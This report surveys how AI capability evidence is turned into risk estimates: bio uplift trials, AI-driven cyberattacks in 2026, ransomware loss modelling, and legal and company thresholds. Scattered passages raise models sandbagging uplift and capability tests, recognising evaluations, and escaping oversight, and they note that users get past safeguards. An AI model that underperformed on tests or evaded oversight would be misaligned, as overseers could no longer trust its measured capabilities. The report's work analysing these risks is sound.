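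Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Benchmarks avoid this problem because experts write the questions. Watching someone do a procedure may also be more useful than reading about it, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, participants who used AI more did no better than those who used it less.

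These results don't show that AI gave no help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures did favour AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. A pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. The trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating its results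 as a worst case.

### Better answers and better plans

On computer-based biology tasks, AI from the same period helped novices much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied 57 novices, who had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI beat the experts, who had no AI and less time.

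Even so, the models often did better alone than when novices used them. The safeguards seem to have made little difference, as 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. This was not a fully randomised trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and they did all the multiple-choice and written tasks.

The studies had different tasks and participants, so comparing 4.16 with 1.4 doesn't show how much of the benefit disappears in a laboratory. But both used o3, Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4, among others. Any of those models would have the same benchmark score in both studies, so the score could not have predicted a large gain in one and a small, uncertain gain in the other.

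Writing a plan falls between answering questions and doing the work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using only the internet. Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

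In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared the same unreleased model across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the study, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans. One group used only the internet, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

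Uplift counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard, even though experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level about as often in chemical cases (69%) as in radiological ones (68%).

Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test. Gupta and colleagues stress that nobody carried out the plans, for ethical reasons, so the ratings are expert opinions about what might work. Someone who writes a plan that impresses an expert could still fail to carry it out, just as most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed.

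*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the evidence on biological uplift as ambiguous, uneven and specific to particular stages of the work. It also raises the possibility that a model will underperform if it recognises an uplift trial. Participants would then get less help than a real attacker would, and the measured uplift would be too low.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so an attacker with a model and the right software can do much more of the work from a computer. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The NCSC's advice to organisations, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, covers "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search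 for and exploit weaknesses.

Security professionals originally used such frameworks to test their organisations' defences. Attackers combined them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex.

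According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The agency said that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, but also that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible if the second refers to speed and scale. The frameworks work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally.

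Suppose an attacker has $1,000, each attempt costs $10, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The attacker can afford 100 attempts and should expect 0.1 break-ins. If the cost falls to 10 cents, the same money buys 10,000 attempts and an expected ten break-ins at the same success rate. If the targets then fix nine tenths of the weaknesses, the expected number falls to one. The attacker's model would have the same benchmark score in all three cases, so numerical models of cyber risk need figures for costs and defences as well as for capability.

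The score of the world's strongest model would have been an even worse guide, because the NCSC attributed much of the rise to cheap open models and illicit resale. CSIS notes that UK AISI was already reporting in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete alone was doubling every few months. That trend was good reason to worry about cyberattacks in general, but it did not show when attackers would adopt the frameworks, how much they would pay for a model or how many organisations had neglected basic security.

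On 1 December the NCSC published a separate warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two models had solved the hardest hacking test that UK AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This result may matter a great deal for future attacks, but it cannot explain the rise in attacks that began in September with cheaper models and familiar weaknesses.

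Capability still mattered. The NCSC described the open models as "capable" as well as cheap, and a model that could not use hacking tools would have been useless however little it cost. The best models' scores may also be an early sign of what cheap models will be able to do later. To make a forecast from those scores, an analyst would need to know how long the delay will be and how many weak systems defenders will have fixed by then.

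The size of the rise is also uncertain. The phrase "a marked rise" gives no number, and the agency relied partly on reports from victims. It said the frameworks were noisy and so easy to detect. Defenders may therefore notice a larger share of AI-driven attacks than of quieter attacks by people, which would make AI's share of all attacks look larger than it is. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier, so the number of detected attacks could fall while the real number rose.

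Defences differ greatly between organisations. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. A forgotten password or digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up within minutes. Two companies facing the same attackers and the same model could therefore face very different levels of danger, depending on whether they had fixed such mistakes before September.

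## Can capability scores be converted into estimates of harm?

Researchers can convert a benchmark score into an estimate of money lost or people killed, but experts have to supply most of the numbers this requires. For cybercrime, they can start from records of past attacks. For biological weapons, they have very few past cases, and for misaligned AI, it is unclear where they should start.

The approach comes from the nuclear industry. The Reactor Safety Study, published by American regulators in 1975, broke a reactor accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first large-scale use of such methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex system. Murray and colleagues want to do the same for AI. An analyst chooses a scenario, breaks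 it into factors, estimates each factor for a world without AI, and picks a benchmark for each one. Experts then estimate how the factors would change as benchmark scores rise, and a simulation combines their answers into a range of losses.

### A ransomware attack without AI

The first step is to choose an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations for cybercrime alone. They consulted cybersecurity experts and settled on nine scenarios, from amateur email fraud to espionage by a leading state.

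Only one of the nine scenarios has estimates from human experts. In it, a criminal group of about ten people attacks a firm with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data and then encrypts it. It demands a ransom for restoring the data and for not publishing it.

The second step is to write the loss as a product:

annual loss = groups × attempts per group × chance of success × loss per success

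The attackers must complete every stage of the attack. The researchers took these stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods.

The third step is to estimate each factor without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains its estimates in unusual detail. The researchers assumed that about 700 criminal outfits rent ransomware from its developers and that 200 of them are groups of roughly the right size. They estimated that 40% of those groups target firms this small. Of those, they estimated that 40% both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that do both break in through software flaws. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten.

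The researchers estimated that a group had enough staff time for about 150 attempts a year. They also divided the number of recorded successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%, which gave 350 attempts. They settled on 200. Because the second calculation used the assumed success rate, the number of attempts and the success rate are not independent estimates.

They estimated that the attackers had a 60% chance of getting into the network. The chances for the later stages, each assuming the earlier ones had succeeded, were 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining higher privileges, 85% for mapping the network, 65% for moving to other machines, 90% for collecting the data, 90% for keeping control of their software, 85% for sending the data out and 80% for encrypting it. Each stage has at least an even chance of success, but the chance of completing all nine is 6.4%, or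 about one attack in 16.

A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and lost business. About 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000, so the expected ransom is $165,000 and the expected total loss is roughly $0.8 million. Ten groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% success rate, cause about $102 million of damage a year.

The researchers checked this baseline against global ransom payments. In their model, the ten groups collect about $20 million a year. If all roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned at the same rate, the total would be about $600 million. The analysis firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. This suggests the baseline is about the right size, but the total would be the same if the ten groups made twice as many attempts with half the success rate.

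Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one reviewer, and an expert who catches a falsified number may still accept an honest mistake.

### From a benchmark task to an attacker's chances

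The fourth step is to choose benchmarks. The researchers looked at more than 20 and used two. Cybench has 40 exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards to the people who reported them.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. Murray and several of the same colleagues had piloted it earlier in 2025 in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, which linked one benchmark, Cybench, to one factor. They ordered the benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For each task, the experts imagined an AI model that could reliably do that task and every easier one but usually failed at harder ones. They then estimated the chance that a criminal with this model would succeed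 at one stage of an attack.

Suppose the experts put a criminal's chance of writing working malware at 25% if the model can do only an easy task, 40% if it can do a medium one and 70% if it can do a hard one. An analyst can draw a line through these points. For a new model that gets halfway from the medium task to the hard one, the analyst could then estimate a 55% chance without consulting the experts again.

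For the ransomware scenario, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in between. They did this alone, discussed the results in a workshop and then estimated everything again. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, in which the researchers present and defend the method, this one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

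The researchers did not have the resources to do that for all nine scenarios, so they also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware scenario. The last column is for a hypothetical AI that could do every task on both benchmarks.

| Factor | Benchmark | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves every task |
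|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | BountyBench | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | BountyBench | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting into the network | BountyBench | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | BountyBench | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | BountyBench | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | Cybench (poor fit) | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | Cybench | 80% | 82% | 84% |
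| Victim pays | Cybench (poor fit) | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | Cybench (poor fit) | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Recovery cost | Cybench | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The four stages missing from the table already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI, so the researchers did not ask about them.

Three of the ten factors have no suitable benchmark. Cybench has only a few exercises with several servers, so it is a weak measure of skill at moving through a company's network. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the researchers used Cybench's cryptography exercises instead, reasoning that stronger encryption gives the criminals more leverage. Some of the other scenarios depend on deceiving employees, which the researchers also had no benchmark for.

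The human experts disagreed strongly about ransom negotiation. Some pointed out that in older models all skills tended to improve together, so a model that was good at programming was probably also good at negotiation. But developers now train models heavily on coding and mathematics, and a model can become excellent at those without getting much better at negotiation.

Real models also don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the researchers had was from OpenAI's o3, which found five of the flaws. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 out of 47. The researchers added up those positions to get 113. Since the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, they treated o3 as a model that could do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually done two of those 14, plus three that were much harder. The experts were therefore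 estimating the effects of a hypothetical model, which was matched to o3 only by a rule of thumb.

### Adding it up

In the sixth step, a computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. With the AI of late 2025, 90% of the estimates of annual loss fell between about $9 million and $1.75 billion, with a peak at $103 million. With AI that solves every task, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion, with a peak at $196 million.

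The baseline of $102 million is a simple product, so it is fairer to compare it with the product of the most likely values in each column, keeping the other four stages as they were, than with the peak of $103 million. The peak of such a lopsided distribution lies far below its average, so its closeness to the baseline doesn't show that AI made no difference. The products are about $250 million for the AI of late 2025 and $560 million for AI that solves every task, or roughly two and a half and five and a half times the baseline. No single factor doubles in the last column, but the loss rises this much because many small increases multiply.

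The nine human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of criminal groups were up to 70% lower.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI from late 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a leading state, it reduced the loss. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which alone can lower an average.

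For example, a baseline estimate might put the most likely number of criminal groups at 10, the lowest possible at 1 and the highest at 40. The researchers' formula for the mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6, which gives 13.5 groups. If an expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the mean falls to 10 and the expected loss drops by about a quarter.

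The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. Their caution is sensible because a change in the shape of a range can look like a change in danger.

### Worms and epidemics

Some researchers base their estimates of harm on what AI enables people to do, instead of on benchmark scores. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used interviews and a forecasting survey to estimate how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

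An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose that one person with this kind of training tries to start an epidemic every two years, that 1% of such people could make the virus, and that 10% of those who made it would succeed. The chance of an epidemic is then 0.05% a year. If AI raises the share who could make the virus from 1% to 11%, the chance rises to 0.55% a year. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss rises from $500 million to $5.5 billion a year.

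An uplift trial could measure the change from 1% to 11%, but not how many people want to start an epidemic. If the true number were a tenth of the one assumed, both losses would also be a tenth as large.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) applied the same approach to malicious programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. They concluded that the main obstacle to making one is finding an "elite exploit", a way into widely used software that works without anyone clicking on anything. They then asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits. In that scenario, the median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage from worms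 rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

These experts agreed that the capability would be dangerous but disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the danger most. A company could therefore use the estimate to decide to test for elite exploits, but the estimate would help it much less in deciding what to do if it found them.

The largest survey of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. It asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether deliberately or by accident. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had gained several specified capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists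 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the two figures correspond to at least 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year. The 1.5% figure depends on a list of capabilities, so a pass on the virology test is not enough to show that the risk is that high.

The institute also asked how various safeguards would change the risk. In a forecast like this, a safeguard can reduce only the part of the risk that it affects. A hypothetical safeguard that removed three quarters of AI's contribution would lower the risk from 1.5% to 0.6%, and one that removed all of it would still leave the original 0.3%.

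Forecasters can check some of their intermediate steps. Parry and colleagues showed forecasters the results of the laboratory trial, in which novices with AI had done worse than predicted, and most of the forecasters then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

The forecasters also thought that an outbreak would become about twice as likely if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, so they evidently expected the total risk to grow by a smaller factor than novices' skills. For example, the total would double if a quarter of the risk grew fivefold and the rest stayed the same. The rest might come from people who are already skilled, or from accidents in laboratories that don't use AI for this kind of work.

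### How much do the experts know?

Experts in the ransomware study disagreed most about the number of groups and the size of the losses, which are also the factors that matter most. Their estimates of these varied far more than their estimates of probabilities, and varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of criminals has no such limit. But the experts also disagreed about how the criminal business works. Some argued that technical skill isn't what keeps newcomers out. LockBit, a large ransomware operation, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang also needs a reputation before victims will believe its threats. Others thought newcomers could use old ransomware code and work without a partner.

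Some answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every task, from the easiest to the hardest.

An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average has reason to be less certain, so the researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges for such estimates. The correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and the distance from the average varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts' ranges were therefore a poor guide to how much to trust their estimates, yet the simulation uses those ranges to calculate the uncertainty of the final result.

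Discussion can reduce disagreement among forecasters without making them more accurate. Parry and colleagues report that forecasts of biological risk converged noticeably after participants saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. The convergence may reflect both the evidence and deference to the group.

Comparing forecasts of rare disasters with events would take far too long to show who is right. The probability of ten years without a large human-caused epidemic is 97% if the true annual chance is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would only slightly favour the lower estimate. It would take almost 250 years without one to favour that estimate by 20 to 1, and AI would change during that time.

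Cybercrime provides far more data, but SaferAI had not yet compared its models with records of real incidents when it published its article. The comparison would be difficult because AI, defences and criminal habits all change at once. Murray and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead use a risk model to predict the results of an uplift trial and publish the prediction before the trial begins.

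The autumn of 2026 offers a rough test of the nine cybercrime models. None of them attributed the change in losses mainly to the number of attempts per attacker. The simulated experts thought that fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Yet the NCSC described the new attack tools mainly as faster, cheaper and more persistent, so the models may have given too little weight to the number of attempts. The agency published no figures that separate extra attempts by existing attackers from attempts by new ones, so its description gives some reason to doubt the models but does not refute them.

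### What the calculation assumes

The cybercrime models assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI. The researchers justify this by noting that determined users can still get around the safeguards on leading models. But they acknowledge that robust safeguards would eliminate the harm from a given model, and that a fuller calculation would include the probability that an attacker gets access. If safeguards kept four fifths of attackers from using the AI of late 2025, and those attackers carried on without it, the annual ransomware loss would be about $130 million instead of $250 million.

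The models also assume that defences stay the same while attackers improve, which makes the estimated losses too high if companies use AI to fix their own software. Other assumptions make the estimates too low, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss, so they leave out much of the danger from rare attacks that cause enormous damage. The scenarios are mostly variations on past crimes, so they omit kinds of attack that only AI would make possible.

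The researchers also treat the main factors as independent, which they are not. Suppose AI doubles the chance that an attack succeeds, and criminals respond to the higher profits by making 50% more attempts. The loss then triples, but a model that holds the number of attempts fixed would predict only a doubling. Victims also respond, since a company that loses enough money will eventually pay for better security.

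A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that reactions such as police action, better defences and new kinds of attack matter more than the details of any single stage. The commenter thought the researchers should instead describe the AI system to experts and ask directly how much damage it would do in a year, since experts can take those reactions into account in their answers. The commenter was also unimpressed that experts agree more readily on narrow questions. If experts agree on the pieces but not on the total, the commenter argued, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the pieces, and the calculation hides that disagreement.

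SaferAI's researchers replied that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, so their disagreement is hard to interpret. With narrow questions, everyone at least estimates the same thing. They cited older research in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates, but conceded that this finding might not apply to their kind of model. They hope to use both methods and compare the results, but had not yet done so because they lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

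The commenter is probably right that a good expert's overall estimate would include things the formula leaves out. But an expert who just answers "$500 million" gives a critic little to check. In the ransomware model, someone with evidence that only 20% of victims pay can replace the 30% figure and see that the baseline loss falls by about $7 million, so this dispute hardly matters.

### The nuclear precedent

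This is the researchers' main defence, and they support it with the history of the Reactor Safety Study. Critics attacked the study when it came out, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected its findings. But the analysts had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures that regulators worried about. The accident at Three Mile Island, also in 1979, began with such minor events. Later analysts corrected the numbers, and regulators eventually set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

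The precedent shows that a flawed estimate can be useful, but it gives less reason to expect that anyone will correct the flaws quickly. Engineers could list the parts of a reactor and study how each one failed. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems have no such list, because people use them for almost anything and the systems can fail in ways that conceal the error. Their paper, based on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on the best methods for modelling AI risk.

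One cautious alternative is to use broad bands instead of exact figures. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors place each risk in a band and record the assumptions behind their choice. Murray and colleagues note that these bands span whole orders of magnitude. The 90% range for the ransomware scenario runs from $9 million to $1.75 billion, so even a band that wide might be too narrow.

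### Why misaligned behaviour is harder

Murray and colleagues believe their method could also cover loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight. They argue that such a case would still involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. However, SaferAI's researchers told the commenter they were pursuing a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

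Criminals held companies to ransom before they had AI, so an analyst can take the harm they did then as a baseline and ask how much AI adds. The baseline for misalignment is zero, because there are no misaligned AI systems without AI. Multiplying zero by an uplift gives zero, so the analyst has to estimate the whole risk from scratch. The same is true of some misuse, such as amateur hackers attacking a uranium plant, which the cybercrime researchers assume doesn't happen today.

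Benchmarks are also less useful for estimating harm from misaligned behaviour than from criminal misuse. A cybersecurity benchmark gives some indication of what a criminal could do with a model, and crime records give some idea of how many criminals will try. For misaligned behaviour, the analyst needs to know the model's own propensity to act harmfully when it has the opportunity, which neither source provides. Propensity tests are the nearest substitute, but a model may recognise them and behave differently.

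A model that deliberately underperformed on capability tests would cause an even wider error, because every estimate that used its scores would be too low, however many experts and scenarios the analyst included. Murray and colleagues expect that, if they added this possibility to their risk models, its probability would matter more than any other number in them. Deliberate underperformance would also affect estimates of misuse, but analysts could at least count the losses of crime victims.

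Copies of an AI system are also much more alike than criminals are. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent and expects one serious failure a year. If the copies fail independently, each with a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, the company will probably see none, one or two failures in a given year and can learn from them. Suppose instead that each year there is a one in 10,000 chance that a hidden flaw shared by all the copies makes them all fail in the same week. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but the company would almost certainly see none for decades, and when failures did occur, all 10,000 copies would fail together.

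## What do laws and AI companies use as thresholds for danger?

Laws on advanced AI mostly use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, while AI companies mostly use a model's capabilities to decide when it needs stronger safeguards. Neither the main European and American laws nor the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set a maximum probability of catastrophe, so people still have to judge what level of danger is acceptable.

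### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, a capability threshold is something a model can do, and a risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) drew this distinction when companies were just beginning to publish safety frameworks. A risk threshold could be, for example, a rule that a new model must not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

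Koessler and colleagues recommended different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. They argued that regulators should use compute as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny and basic precautions, but not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, because compute is a poor proxy for risk. In their view, capability thresholds should be the main trigger for additional safeguards or a pause. Risk thresholds would be the ideal basis for such decisions, but they thought risk estimates were too unreliable to follow mechanically.

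They recommended that companies start with a limit on risk and work backwards to a capability. In the invented bioterrorism example used earlier, someone with the right training tries to start an epidemic every two years, and 10% of those who can make the virus succeed. If society will accept at most an extra 0.1 percentage points of epidemic risk a year, AI can raise the share of trained attackers who can make the virus by no more than two percentage points, since 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.001. The company would then set its capability threshold at the level where a model gives that much help.

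If attempts are really ten times rarer, the same limit on risk would allow an increase of 20 points. A capability threshold derived this way is only as reliable as the guess about how many people will try. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely that was.

### What the laws count

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
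|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which the law presumes to pose systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days |
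| California's SB 53, additional duties | Those developers if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers, on a similar compute and revenue test | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

The European duties have applied since August 2025 and the Californian ones since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A 2023 US executive order also used 10^26 operations as a threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

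The hypothetical model described earlier, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the European threshold. With 24 trillion tokens it would take about 1.01 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold. The extra text would hardly make a safe model dangerous, but crossing the threshold brings extra testing and paperwork, not a ban. A provider can also argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite the compute, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

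Once a developer falls under these laws because of the compute it uses, other measures apply. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, asks providers to define tiers of systemic risk by capabilities, and allows them to add propensities or risk estimates. SB 53 similarly leaves large developers to choose their own capability thresholds.

California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It sets no numerical threshold for likelihood, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance qualifies.

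Some campaigners want to use compute in a way that Koessler and colleagues advised against. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would block training runs above a compute limit. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss unknown ways for a system to fail, and that regulators need to act before an uncontrollable system exists, when there is no trained model to test.

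Agreeing on a compute limit would be difficult. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed treaties in which regulation would begin at limits from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Better algorithms would also make any fixed limit too loose over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad capability tests to lower the limit when models reached the same performance with less compute. Their scheme would still depend on capability tests, but a mistake in one would move the limit instead of wrongly clearing a particular model. People who think the first serious failure could be irreversible have the strongest reason to support a compute limit. Others would find it hard to justify banning a model because of its size alone.

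### Company frameworks

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers AI that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make existing kinds of weapon, and the other covers AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. A third threshold covers AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams.

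The remaining threshold concerns misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and it depends on how a system is used as well as on its capabilities. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and deceptively. The same model could meet it when used inside an AI company but not in a customer-service chat.

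For each threshold, Anthropic says what a developer should be able to argue. For the first, the developer should have a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not put a number on "significantly". It also writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed, and acknowledges that companies may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

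Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. When a model passes a threshold, Anthropic is therefore no longer committed to taking every measure it thinks is needed.

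The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of capability. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without additional measures.

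The companies also define catastrophe differently. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's policy focuses on existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The company addresses California's much lower threshold of 50 casualties in separate documents. So a "low" risk of catastrophe at one company can't be compared directly with a "low" risk at another.

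The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings, and its "red lines" mark where risk becomes intolerable. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release, while one in the red zone calls for suspending development or deployment. Assessors consider the deployment environment and the source of the threat as well as the model's capabilities, so the framework describes risk more fully than a list of capabilities would. However, it doesn't assign probabilities to the zones.

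### When is a threshold crossed?

Even a capability threshold can be hard to apply. In a November 2026 exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan research on biology problems. Experts estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. But they rated no plan above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the company's second biological threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but complains that nobody outside the company knows what higher number would have changed it.

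One way to meet the threshold for automated research is for AI to advance twice as fast as expected without significant help from AI, provided that automation is a plausible major cause of the speedup. For example, if "effective compute" had been growing 9-fold each year (3-fold from more chips and 3-fold from better algorithms), doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold, or two years' progress in one.

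METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at about 1.9 times, just under the threshold of 2, but the range of its estimate extends well above 2. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, and Mowshowitz objects. The estimate narrows the dispute, but someone still has to decide how much of the range may lie above 2 before the safeguards should apply.

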